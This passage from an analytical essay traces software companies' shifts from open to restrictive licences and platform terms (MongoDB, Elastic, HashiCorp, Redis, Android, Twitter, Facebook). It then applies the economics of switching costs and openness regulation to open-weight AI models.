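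MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the SSPL and revised the text during the review, but never got approval. The new licence also did not keep Amazon out of the market. AWSInsider's *AWS Addresses Open Source Controversy with Launch of Open Distro for Elasticsearch* (2019) reported that Amazon had launched DocumentDB, a service that works with programs written for MongoDB, in January 2019. The SSPL covers MongoDB's code, so it cannot stop competitors from writing their own compatible programs.

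### Elastic, 2021

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies use on their own data, and Kibana, which displays the results. In April 2018 Elastic wrote that it had not changed the Apache 2.0 licence on these products' existing code, "and we never will". It later broke that promise, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, then quoted it in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*.

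In January 2021 Elastic announced that, from version 7.11, users would have to choose between the SSPL and Elastic's own licence, neither of which counts as open source. In *Doubling down on open, Part II*, Elastic blamed cloud providers that sold its products as a service without contributing back. Its main target was Amazon, which had sold an Elasticsearch service since 2015. The two companies were also in court over Amazon's use of the Elasticsearch trademark. They resolved that dispute in February 2022, according to Elastic's *Amazon*.

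Amazon announced a fork a week later and launched it as OpenSearch in April. The fork was based on Elasticsearch 7.10, the last version under Apache 2.0. Amazon denied forcing Elastic to do anything and said Elastic simply wanted to lock others out and build a bigger business. It also listed nine changes it had submitted to Elasticsearch and said it had made more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the search library Elasticsearch is built on.

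The new terms also affected much smaller companies. WP Tavern's *ElasticPress.io Service Considers Next Move after Elasticsearch Abandons Open Source Licensing* describes how a search service for WordPress sites had to work out whether it could continue as before.

On 29 August 2024, Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option. It applies to the free part of the code, according to ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source, but can it regain the community’s trust*.

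### HashiCorp, 2023, and the Business Source License

HashiCorp's best-known product is Terraform, which sets up servers and other cloud services from written instructions. On 10 August 2023 the company moved future releases of its products from the Mozilla Public License (MPL), a weak copyleft licence, to the Business Source License (BSL). The database company MariaDB had developed the BSL in 2013.

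Unlike the SSPL, the BSL has an expiry date. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the program, and use it for anything except "production", meaning real work as opposed to testing and development. The company issuing the licence can also permit some production use. HashiCorp permits all of it except selling a hosted or embedded version that competes with its own paid products.

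A product counts as competing if its maker charges for it, or for support, and its features overlap significantly with HashiCorp's. A bank can therefore run Terraform for its own departments, and the licence also allows free rivals. A product that did not compete when released does not break the terms just because HashiCorp later adds similar features. Anyone whose use falls outside these limits must buy a commercial licence or stop. People who break the terms lose their rights to every version under the licence.

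Each version that HashiCorp releases under the Business Source License (BSL) becomes open source four years after its publication. HashiCorp released Terraform 1.6, the first version under the BSL, in October 2023, so it will come under the Mozilla Public License in October 2027. The change is automatic, and a new owner could not cancel it, because the licence already grants the future rights. Other companies that use the BSL can choose a shorter period but not a longer one.

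Each version becomes open four years after its own release, so the newest four years of work are always restricted. A competitor that waits for a version to open gets four-year-old code without the later security fixes, which open on their own later dates. HashiCorp could also publish future versions under a licence with no expiry date.

Unlike Elastic, HashiCorp said it worked closely with the big cloud providers, and it blamed "other vendors" for using open-source work commercially without giving much back. In Runtime's *HashiCorp closes a door*, co-founder Armon Dadgar doubted that "asking them politely" would change those vendors' behaviour.

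Terraform users and competing companies responded with a manifesto that asked HashiCorp to return permanently to an open licence. They objected that nobody could be sure what HashiCorp would later treat as competition. By the time they started a fork on 25 August, more than 100 companies and 1,000 people supported them. The fork, OpenTofu, uses the MPL and belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. IBM bought HashiCorp in 2025.

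### Redis, 2024

Redis is a program that stores data in memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. In 2018, the company behind it put some add-ons under stricter terms. To reassure users worried about the main program, the company wrote that the program's licence "is BSD and will always remain BSD" (Redis, 2018).

Redis broke that promise on 20 March 2024. From version 7.4, users had to choose between the SSPL and Redis's own restrictive licence. Redis said most of its commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers, which were turning its investment into a commodity. Those providers would now have to negotiate terms with Redis. Microsoft, which already sold a Redis service, publicly backed the change.

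A Redis spokesperson called the new licence "the only way to compete with Amazon and Google", according to ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete"*. The spokesperson compared it to Meta's Llama licence, which requires only the largest companies to get permission.

Eight days after the announcement, a group of Redis contributors launched Valkey, a fork under the BSD licence at the Linux Foundation. Amazon and Google both contribute to it. On 1 May 2025 Redis followed Elastic's example and added the AGPL as an option, starting with version 8.

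### Effects on company finances

The companies hoped that stricter licences would bring in more money. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) looked for this effect in the revenue, market value and net income of four listed companies: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which makes data-streaming software. Redis is privately owned, so its accounts are not public.

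Revenue kept growing after the licence changes, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four companies was profitable at the time.

This is weak evidence that relicensing failed. The companies presented it largely as a defence against competitors. Steady growth could count as success if those competitors would otherwise have taken more and more of their customers, but nobody knows what would have happened under the old licences. The comparison included only about a year of figures after HashiCorp's change and none from before Confluent's, because Confluent was still private when it relicensed. Stock markets also rose and fell for unrelated reasons. RedMonk, an analyst firm, disclosed that Elastic, HashiCorp and MongoDB were its clients.

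### Effects on contributors

In *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), Dawn Foster studied who wrote the code before and after the licence changes. Foster works for CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities. She counted commits (saved sets of changes) in each program's main repository and identified contributors' employers from their profiles, email addresses and manual searches. The table shows how many people made at least ten commits to Elasticsearch, or at least five to the others, in the year before and the year after each change. For Redis, the second period is only six months.

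| Program | Employees before | Outsiders before | Employees after | Outsiders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 67 | 3 | 65 | 2 |
| Terraform | 21 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Redis | 6 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost no regular outside contributors because they had almost none. At Redis, the 12 regular outside contributors made 54 per cent of all commits in the year before the licence change, compared with 28 per cent for the six employees. The 12 included people from Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. Within six months of the change, all of them had stopped contributing regularly, and most had moved to Valkey.

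In its first six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten companies, and 18 of them had worked on Redis before. OpenTofu had 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations in its first year. None had contributed to Terraform, so they had to learn the code from scratch. Spacelift employees wrote more than half of the new lines. Amazon controlled OpenSearch until September 2024 and did most of the work on it, but the share of new lines written by Amazon's regular contributors fell from 80 per cent in the first year to 63 per cent in the last.

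Foster concludes that the forks drew on a wider range of organisations than the originals, especially when a foundation ran them from the start. But she chose these three cases because they had produced forks, which is unusual after a licence change. She counted about 18 projects that companies had moved away from open-source licences since 2018, and found only five lasting forks, all from licence changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. Commits also leave out much of the work on a project, such as planning and answering questions, and do not show how many users switched.

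### Cloud competition or bait and switch?

Foster's figures also help to test the companies' complaint that others took without giving back. They support Elastic's complaint fairly well. In the year before the licence change, outsiders with at least ten commits made only 94 in total, while Elastic's own regular contributors made 6,477. Amazon made only nine submissions, although it had sold a service based on Elastic's software for years. Elastic may have been partly responsible, since Foster notes that it never built a strong base of outside contributors. The figures for Terraform's main code also fit HashiCorp's complaint, as the two regular outsiders added just 84 lines in a year. But Foster's count leaves out the plugins and modules that made Terraform useful, which many more people wrote.

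The complaint is much less convincing for Redis. Its employees added about 80 per cent of the new lines, but a few very large changes inflated that figure, and outsiders made most of the commits. Redis could still argue that Amazon and Google earned far more from the program than their contributions were worth. That is a dispute about how to divide the money, which is very different from the 2018 complaint that cloud providers were selling code "they didn't develop".

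Critics thought the companies had used openness to attract users and then taken it away. They often call these changes "rug pulls", and *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) also uses the phrase. InfoQ (2021) reported that the programmer Drew DeVault told Elastic its program belonged to all 1,573 contributors. Edge wrote that HashiCorp's move felt "a bit like a bait-and-switch scheme", but admitted that it did not strictly meet the definition.

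The broken promises at Elastic and Redis support this view, and so does the timing. MongoDB changed its licence a year after going public, and HashiCorp did so less than two years after going public. HashiCorp's founders had praised open source in their 2021 prospectus, according to Runtime's *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL*. RedMonk and Foster blame pressure from investors, though they cite no internal records. Foster also quotes the software researcher Dirk Riehle, who argues that companies relicense once their product is established and they have less need for the goodwill of open source.

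It is much harder to show that the companies planned this from the start. Shay Banon published Elasticsearch as open source in 2010, two years before he co-founded Elastic. Redis is also older than the company that now owns it. HashiCorp's contributor agreement gave it the power to relicense, but a company may want that power as a precaution, without yet intending to use it.

The two explanations also overlap. Cloud providers have little reason to copy a program that nobody uses, so the popularity that openness brings also attracts the competition the companies complained about. The evidence best supports the view that these companies changed their minds when openness became more expensive and they could withstand losing some goodwill.

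### Why Elastic and Redis partly reversed course

Elastic and Redis both say that their restrictive licences worked. When Elastic announced its return to open source, Banon wrote that the company had expected Amazon to create a fork. He said that three years later Amazon was fully committed to its fork, OpenSearch, customers no longer confused the two products as much, and Elastic felt safe returning to open source. Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the change "achieved our goal" because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had hurt the company's relationship with its community.

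These accounts are convenient for the companies because they present the loss of Amazon's support as a success. In March 2024, Redis said that cloud providers would need to agree terms with it, and did not mention creating a fork as a goal. Amazon and Google avoided agreeing terms by backing the fork, Valkey.

But their choice of licence fits the claim that the danger had passed. In 2018 Redis rejected the AGPL for its add-ons partly because it "does not prevent cloud providers" from building services on the code. The AGPL still allows this, but by 2025 it carried less risk because Amazon and Google had their own software to sell.

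Redis also had more damage to repair than Elastic, which may be why it returned to an open-source licence after 13 months, while Elastic took three and a half years. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of Redis, rejoined the company in November 2024 and found that colleagues had long been arguing for the AGPL. Writing as antirez, he said that the SSPL had "failed to be accepted by the community" and that he wanted his new code to be open source.

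Neither Elastic nor Redis went back to its original licence. Apache 2.0 and BSD let a business build the program into its own closed product, which the AGPL generally rules out. Redis had noted in 2018 that some large companies forbid their developers to use AGPL code. Only the forks now release new versions under the old permissive licences, OpenSearch under Apache 2.0 and Valkey under BSD.

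## Android, Twitter and Facebook: platforms that opened to developers and then tightened

Elastic and Redis could impose stricter terms only on new versions, but Twitter and Facebook could disable products that developers had already built, because those products reached their services through APIs. Google's Android is in between. Phone makers can copy the base system and keep it, but most of them also want Google's apps, which Google licenses on terms it sets.

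### Android: an open base and closed apps

Google published Android's source code in October 2008, as the first Android phone went on sale. It released most of it under the Apache 2.0 licence, so phone makers did not have to pay to use it. Google earned its money from advertising, and cheap phones brought more people to its search engine.

Google then put much of what people expect from an Android phone outside the public code. Early public versions included apps for search, music and calendars. Google replaced many of these with closed apps and largely stopped improving the open ones, as the journalist Ron Amadeo documented in 2013. In 2012 it also introduced Google Play Services, a closed program that gives other apps functions such as notifications and maps. Google could update it directly, without waiting for slow phone makers to pass on a new version of Android. But apps that relied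 on it often failed on phones with only the public code. Amazon, which sells tablets with its own version of Android, had to build an app store and replacements for some of Google's services.

Google also used contracts to discourage such versions. In July 2018 the European Commission fined it €4.34 billion over three kinds of agreement, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) summarises:

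- Manufacturers that wanted Google's app store, the Play Store, had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser too.
- To get the Play Store and Google Search, they had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- Google shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and network operators that agreed not to install a rival search service on a set range of devices.

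The promise about unapproved versions did the most to discourage forks, because a manufacturer that used a fork on one phone risked losing the Play Store on all its other phones. In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone running Aliyun, an operating system from Alibaba. Alibaba said Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer. Google said Aliyun was an incompatible version of Android, which Alibaba denied.

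Google argued that it was preventing fragmentation, in which an app that works on one Android phone fails on another. The Commission concluded that the agreements protected Google's dominance in search and the resulting advertising revenue. In 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the part of the case about the revenue-sharing deals and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026. It held that the General Court had been entitled to reject Google's justifications for the rule against unapproved versions of Android. Google maintains that Android offers choice, according to *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine* (Horne, 2026).

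### Fewer releases of Android's source code

Google had always developed most of Android privately and published the code when a version was finished, but it built some parts in public, including the Bluetooth software. In March 2025 it decided to move all the work to private branches, which only companies with a licence for Google's apps can see, because the public and private copies had diverged and engineers were wasting time reconciling them. In *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025), Android Authority found this reason convincing and gave examples of conflicts between the two copies. It expected little effect on most developers, though outsiders who wanted to contribute would work with code that was weeks or months old.

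Google promised to keep publishing the source code of new Android releases. In January 2026 it cut source releases from four a year to two, saying this would simplify development and make the code more stable, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). It said it would still publish security patches every month.

The new schedule gave Google's own Pixel phones a longer head start. In September 2026 they received Android 17 QPR1, but Google did not publish the source code. GrapheneOS (2026), a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, complained that the update gave app developers new functions that other manufacturers could not offer. It said Google had last done this with Honeycomb, a 2011 version for tablets. The project also accused Google of withholding fixes for security flaws in standard Android code. According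 to *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start* (Rudra, 2026), those fixes were missing from both the regular monthly bulletin and the private previews that other manufacturers receive.

Google's need for simpler development may explain why it publishes new features less often, but not why Pixel owners should get fixes for shared code three months before anyone else, if GrapheneOS is right that they do. Google published the missing source code with its next update in early December, its first full release since June. Keverenge (2026), in *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code*, expects the next full release with Android 18, in the second quarter of 2027.

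### Twitter: limits on rival apps, then charges for everyone

Twitter opened its API in 2006, and outside programmers soon wrote apps for reading and posting tweets. In 2010 Twitter bought one of these apps, Tweetie, and turned it into the official iPhone app. In 2011 it told developers not to build apps that reproduced its own.

On 16 August 2012, Twitter (2012) backed up this advice with a limit. New apps that worked like Twitter's own would need permission to have more than 100,000 users. Existing apps above that number could grow until they had doubled in size. Twitter also required every program using the API to identify itself, and changed how many requests each could make per hour.

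Twitter said it wanted to prevent abuse and give users a consistent experience. Preventing abuse fits the identification rule, which applied to every program, but not the limit on users, which applied mainly to apps that competed with Twitter's own. In the same announcement, Twitter sorted outside apps into four groups and said it wanted to restrict one of them, the apps that let ordinary users interact with tweets, such as Tweetbot and Echofon. It encouraged companies that analysed tweets for businesses, although they can collect far more data than someone reading on a phone. Twitter sold advertising by then and had an obvious interest in getting people to use its own apps, but Twitter did not mention this in the announcement.

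Developers were angry, and critics told the BBC that the rules would stifle innovation (*Twitter changes provokes anger from developers*). The limit also made it harder to test an app. *Twitter API Version 1.1* (2012) records a point made by Paul Haddad, one of Tweetbot's creators, that someone might try the app, dislike it and still use up one of the places permanently. Tweetbot's makers later charged $20 for the Mac version, partly because they could sell only a limited number of copies.

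Developers who had stayed within the limit still lost their apps. In January 2023, three months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company cut off Tweetbot and other rival apps without warning, then changed its rules to ban them. In February it announced that it would end free API access. Musk said that scammers were using free access to run bots, and that charging about $100 a month and checking identities would help stop them.

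Twitter announced the new prices on 29 March, according to a letter from researchers published by Nieman Lab. A free tier remained. It let programs post up to 1,500 tweets a month but gave them almost no ability to read other people's, which researchers need to do. Musk may well have been worried about bots, but spammers could still post for free, so these terms look more like an attempt to make people pay for Twitter's data.

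Large-scale access now cost $42,000 a month, and Twitter closed its free programme for academics. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, counted 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number had grown by a median of 25 per cent a year until 2023, then fell by 13 per cent after Twitter introduced the charges. The eventual loss is probably larger, because many of the 2024 studies would have used data collected earlier. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigned against the charges, surveyed 167 researchers and found that they had cancelled, halted or moved more than 100 projects, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Because the survey asked people whom the change had affected, it does not show what share of all Twitter research suffered.

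### Facebook: why it withdrew friends' data

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. Zuckerberg thought more apps should be social, so that a calendar, for example, could show friends' birthdays. Apps could collect data about the people who installed them and about those people's friends, even if the friends had not installed the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access to friends' data, and it gave existing apps a year to adapt.

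Facebook had good privacy reasons for the change. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had complained that apps could see information that users had restricted to friends. The maker of one quiz app gathered data on up to 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. PBS reported that Six4Three, a developer that sued Facebook over the change, had an app called Pikinis that searched for photos of a user's friends in swimwear.

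Six4Three's lawsuit also brought out other motives. Six4Three had obtained internal Facebook emails, which a Californian court had sealed. In November 2018 the UK House of Commons' DCMS Committee ordered Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, to hand them over while he was in London on business. The committee published 250 pages on 5 December and quoted from them at length in its final report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019).

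In October 2012 Zuckerberg suggested charging developers about ten cents per user per year to read Facebook's data, including data on users' friends. Developers could cover the fee by buying advertisements or using Facebook's payment system. Later that month he wrote that he was "getting more on board with locking down some parts of platform", including friends' data. In the same email he doubted that data leaks posed as much strategic risk to Facebook as a colleague thought. In November he argued that an app that helped people share elsewhere might benefit the world, but that it was "not good for us" if Facebook got none of those posts in return.

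These emails were written well over a year before Facebook announced the change, and they are mostly about revenue and growth. They do not prove that Facebook adopted the charges Zuckerberg was considering. Facebook said it had explored several business models but kept the platform free and did not require developers to buy advertising, according to ITPro's *Published Facebook documents expose data sharing agreements, Android firmware exploits*. Still, in September 2013 an employee preparing a presentation wrote that apps would have to spend $250,000 a year on Facebook's mobile advertisements to keep access to data.

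Facebook also treated competitors differently. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, it let users find their Facebook friends. Justin Osofsky, an executive, proposed cutting off Vine's access that day, and Zuckerberg answered, "Yup, go for it." Nobody in the published exchange mentioned privacy. The next day Osofsky published a post complaining about apps that copied Facebook's features. He did not name Vine, but the company was at least partly open about its commercial reason. The committee wrote that such refusals "inevitably" led to the businesses failing. That is too strong for Vine, which lasted almost four more years and which Twitter had its own reasons for closing.

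Some companies kept access that others lost. Emails from early 2015 show Facebook arranging special permissions for Netflix, Airbnb and Lyft, covering different kinds of information about users' friends. Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) said its extensions were short-term and kept people from losing functions while developers updated their apps. It also accused Six4Three of cherry-picking emails. Both points deserve some weight, because a sudden cut-off could have broken popular apps and the published emails came from a company that was suing Facebook. But the FTC later found arrangements that lasted until 2018, which short-term extensions would not explain.

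Further documents from the case made Facebook's privacy explanation look more calculated. In November 2019, Reuters reported that Facebook staff had planned to announce the restrictions together with new privacy features, and had called this the "Switcharoo Plan". Facebook said Six4Three had taken the documents out of context.

### What the US courts decided

The FTC used similar evidence when it sued Facebook for monopolisation in December 2020. It objected to the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and to Facebook's policy of denying API access to competing apps. In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg held that even a monopolist may generally refuse to deal with its competitors. He accepted that cutting off particular apps might have been illegal, but Facebook had done so in 2013, too long ago for the injunction the FTC wanted.

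Boasberg let the FTC challenge the acquisitions in a revised complaint, but not the API policy. In April 2023, a federal appeals court rejected a group of states' challenge to the policy. After a trial over Instagram and WhatsApp, Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

In these rulings, the judges did not endorse Facebook's claim that it had acted to protect privacy. They were deciding whether competition law allowed the conduct, and a company can lawfully shut out a rival for entirely commercial reasons.

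### Testing a company's explanation

Zuckerberg's public explanation for the 2014 change was plausible, since some apps had abused people's data. But he would also have had good reason to give it if he had mainly wanted more revenue. When a company has both a safety or privacy reason and a profit reason to close a platform, even an honest public statement cannot show how much each one mattered.

Internal records can help reveal a company's motive, especially if managers wrote them before settling on a public explanation. Without them, outsiders have to infer the motive from who is restricted. A company worried about privacy should restrict the apps that expose the most personal data, even if they belong to valued partners. If it cuts off a rival but lets a partner keep access to similar data, it needs to explain the difference.

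## When opening early and closing later pays

Twitter let outsiders use its API for free for years, then charged heavily once researchers and companies had come to depend on it. Economists have studied this kind of pricing intensively since the 1980s, in markets from banking to computers. Their theories also apply to AI models. One important difference is that a developer cannot take back published weights the way Twitter could end free access.

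### Cheap at first, expensive later

A company has reason to sell cheaply at first if its customers will later find it costly to leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of research on switching costs, shows this with two identical sellers and a customer who buys once in each of two periods.

Suppose two companies sell a product that costs 5 to make, and switching sellers costs the customer 3. In the second period, the company that made the first sale can charge just under 8, because its rival cannot charge less than 5 without losing money and the customer would also spend 3 on switching. Both companies expect this, so they compete for the first sale until its price falls to 2. The customer pays about 10 in total, which is what the two products cost to make.

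Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs", but the customer in the example loses nothing overall because the early discount makes up for the later high price. The discount is only that large if sellers compete fiercely for the first sale. They think that in practice switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Customers also tend to buy too much while the product is cheap and too little afterwards.

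Publishing a model's weights is like a free introductory offer, except that the offer never ends. A developer selling a closed successor therefore cannot charge a customer more than a rival's price plus the cost of switching, or more than the improvement over the old model is worth to that customer.

### Giving away one product to sell another

A developer can also profit from a free model if the model is a complement to something it sells. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that smart companies try to turn their products' complements into commodities, which many suppliers sell at low prices. When Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM for the PC, it kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Competition among them made PCs cheap, so people bought more PCs and Microsoft sold more software.

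On its own, this gives a developer a reason to keep publishing. It explains closing only if the other business stops funding the free product or the company starts selling the model itself. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but the server software sold poorly and the company's later owner dropped the browser.

A company can also give away too much. Spolsky criticised Sun, a computer maker, for promoting both free software and Java, which let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine. Both moves pushed prices towards cost, leaving Sun with no obvious product to sell at a good margin.

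A start-up that publishes its weights and makes its money by hosting them has a similar problem, because other companies can host them too. One person interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) thought start-ups were unlikely to open their models because "the model itself is all they have", while big companies have other services to sell. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral wrote licence terms for hosting companies to try to keep some of the income from hosting.

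### Inviting competitors to reassure customers

Some customers must spend a lot to set up a product before they benefit from it. They may worry that the seller will raise its price afterward. The seller can then lose the sale even if it intends to keep the price low, because it has no way to guarantee that.

In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) showed that a monopolist in this position can earn more by committing to let competitors in later. Second-sourcing means arranging for another company to supply the same product.

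For example, suppose a product costs nothing to make and is worth 5 to a customer this year and 10 next year, but setting it up costs the customer 8. If the seller will have no competitors next year, the customer expects to pay the full 10 then. Only this year's 5 is left to cover the setup cost of 8, so the customer would refuse the product even if it were free this year. If competitors will drive next year's price down to zero, the customer keeps the whole 10 and is willing to pay up to 7 this year (5 + 10 − 8), so the seller can earn 7 instead of nothing.

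If set-up costs are only 3, the seller gains nothing by inviting competitors. It can charge 2 this year and 10 next year without them, or 12 this year and nothing next year with them. This matches Farrell and Gallini's finding that the commitment raises profits only when set-up costs are large.

Publishing a model's weights is a commitment of this kind, provided the licence lets other companies host the model. But in Farrell and Gallini's argument, the seller starts as the only supplier and faces competition later. That is closer to delayed opening, as with Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4, than to opening early and closing later.

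A developer that closes its later models removes the reassurance just as customers have finished setting up. They are still protected from price rises on the old model, but not on upgrades. Customers who expect this have less reason to adopt the open model.

### How many users have to pay

Suppose a developer that keeps all its models closed earns 2 now. Of its 10 users, 6 stay and later pay 1 each, so it earns 8 in total. If it opens its first model instead, it earns nothing now but gains 40 users, and later earns 1 from each user who pays for a closed successor. Opening first earns more only if more than 8 of the 40 users, or 20 per cent, pay for the successor.

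The developer can therefore earn more by opening early, even if the share of users who pay is much lower than the 60 per cent it would have kept by staying closed. The break-even share is the closed plan's total earnings divided by the number of users that opening attracts. If opening attracted only 20 users, 40 per cent would have to pay.

The threshold also depends on other assumptions. If the developer needs money now and counts later income at half its value, the closed plan is worth 5 and the threshold rises to 25 per cent. If each free user immediately brings in 0.1 through a complement such as cloud computing, the developer earns 4 before closing, and only 10 per cent of users need to convert.

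The developer's old weights make it harder to turn free users into paying ones. Users who are satisfied with the free model, whether they run it themselves or rent it from a host, have no reason to pay for the new one. The developer may have to lower the successor's price to win them over. If it can charge only 0.5, it needs 40 per cent of the 40 users to pay. A developer that never published its first model's weights can switch that model off, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

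Running a model still costs money even when its weights are free. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that users need specialised processors, machine-learning staff, and ways to test and monitor the model, and that only a small share of the companies buying AI services have all of these. Old weights also fall behind as closed models improve, so the share of customers willing to pay for a closed model should grow over time. But a rival's newer open model can replace the old one, in which case the developer may have spent its early income building an audience for the rival.

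*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) roughly estimates that the narrowing gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier would raise the share of customers choosing an alternative to the closed models from 19 to 39 per cent.

Some indirect evidence on conversion comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many companies' models. Closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones 23 cents, although the open models performed about 90 per cent as well, according to research by Nagle and Yue that MIT Sloan describes. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that closed models still handled about two-thirds of the tokens in late 2025. Many users were evidently willing to pay more for a model they preferred.

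By June 2026 that had changed. Tunguz reports that open-weight models then accounted for 69.1 per cent of the tokens in a snapshot of OpenRouter's traffic. Both figures count tokens on a service where switching is unusually easy, and do not measure how many users of an open model went on to pay for its closed successor.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The example takes the number of loyal users as given and treats a model as either fully open or fully closed. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026), the number of loyal users and the degree of openness both depend on the companies' decisions.

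Their model has two periods and three companies. In the first period, an incumbent developer is the only supplier of AI models. In the second, an entrant offers a rival model. The third company, a deployer, adapts a developer's model into a product for the public, as Cursor does for programmers. The better the deployer adapts the model, the more people use the product.

The incumbent moves first, choosing a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness between zero and a fixed maximum. Openness here covers anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. In the second period, both developers announce their terms, and the entrant always charges the low fee. The deployer then picks one developer and adapts that developer's model.

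Two things from the first period affect that choice. By using the incumbent's model, the deployer has learned how to adapt it, and Xu and colleagues write *k* for how much each unit of use teaches. This learning does not help with the entrant's model. The incumbent's published tools and technical information do, because the deployer can reuse them. At equal fees, the deployer stays with the incumbent if

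*k* × first-period use ≥ first-period openness.

Greater openness helps the entrant, but it also encourages use, which builds loyalty. Within the range that Xu and colleagues study, it helps the entrant more than it builds loyalty. A lower fee encourages use without helping the entrant.

The incumbent has three sensible strategies left. The table shows how they work out in one of the paper's numerical examples, with fees of 2.5 and 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

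| Strategy | Learning (*k*) | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant |
| Defend | 0.192 to 0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Incumbent |
| Dominate | 0.237 to 0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Incumbent |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by staying almost closed, which would reduce use in the first period too much. It does better by opening fully, charging the high fee and letting the deployer leave (Harvest).

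Once *k* passes 0.192, the later income is worth protecting, so the incumbent cuts its openness from 1.5 to 0.32 to limit how much the entrant benefits from what the incumbent publishes (Defend). The deployer's first-period effort falls by almost half. As learning gets stronger, the deployer loses more by leaving, so the incumbent can increase its openness slightly without causing the deployer to leave.

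Above 0.237, the incumbent also cuts its fee (Dominate). The low fee leads to much more use and therefore more learning, so the incumbent can publish far more and still keep the deployer. It gives up first-period income in return for second-period fees. Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning becomes more specific to one model.

None of these strategies involves opening early and closing later. Xu and colleagues assume that the incumbent cannot become less open in the second period, but it would not want to anyway. The second period is the last, so neither developer risks helping a future rival, and both open fully. Under Defend, the incumbent goes from mostly closed to fully open, the reverse of what Meta did between Llama and Muse Spark.

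The theory also leaves out deployers that run the weights themselves and rival companies that host them. It assumes the deployer pays the developer's fee however open the AI model is, so old weights never become a free substitute. It is therefore more useful for explaining how much a company discloses while selling a hosted service than when it stops publishing weights.

### Rules that require openness

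Xu and colleagues also consider a law requiring full openness. An incumbent using Harvest would change nothing, but one using Defend would have to open up. This would raise total welfare, which they define as the companies' profits plus the benefit to users.

Under Dominate, the rule can reduce welfare. At full openness the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee at first. With *k* at 0.26, Xu and colleagues' formulas give an openness of 1.41 without the rule, so the rule adds very little openness. But the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. The greater openness raises its second-period effort only from 13.6 to 14.1. Welfare falls by about 3 per cent. They call this an "openness trap".

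In this example, the trap occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the paper's range. It also disappears if some of what the deployer learns is useful with the entrant's model. The cut-off for this transferable learning is a coefficient of about 0.005, compared with about 0.26 for learning tied to the incumbent's model. The result is a good reason to expect developers to change their prices in response to an openness rule, but a weak reason to oppose such rules in general.

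*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a milder rule, under which a regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and penalizes models that fall short. The penalty represents the cost of duties from which open models are exempt, as they partly are under the EU's AI Act.

The rule affects the decisions of two companies, a generalist that owns a general-purpose model and a specialist that can improve it for a particular field. They bargain over how to split the revenue, the generalist chooses an openness level between 0 and 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Openness makes improvement cheaper, but the specialist pays more of the running costs. The generalist receives a smaller share of the revenue and gains only a better reputation in return.

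Without regulation, the generalist tends to close its model completely if it already performs well, because it can earn plenty without the specialist's improvements. A weaker model may need those improvements to earn much, so partial openness can be profitable. Qiu and colleagues note that this fits Google's practice of releasing weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones.

The fit is less impressive than it seems, because the analysis also assumes that a stronger model costs more to open, partly due to the work of managing safety risks. The result is therefore partly built in. But *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) cites an empirical study by Habibi that also found that the incentive to open a model may weaken as the model approaches the frontier.

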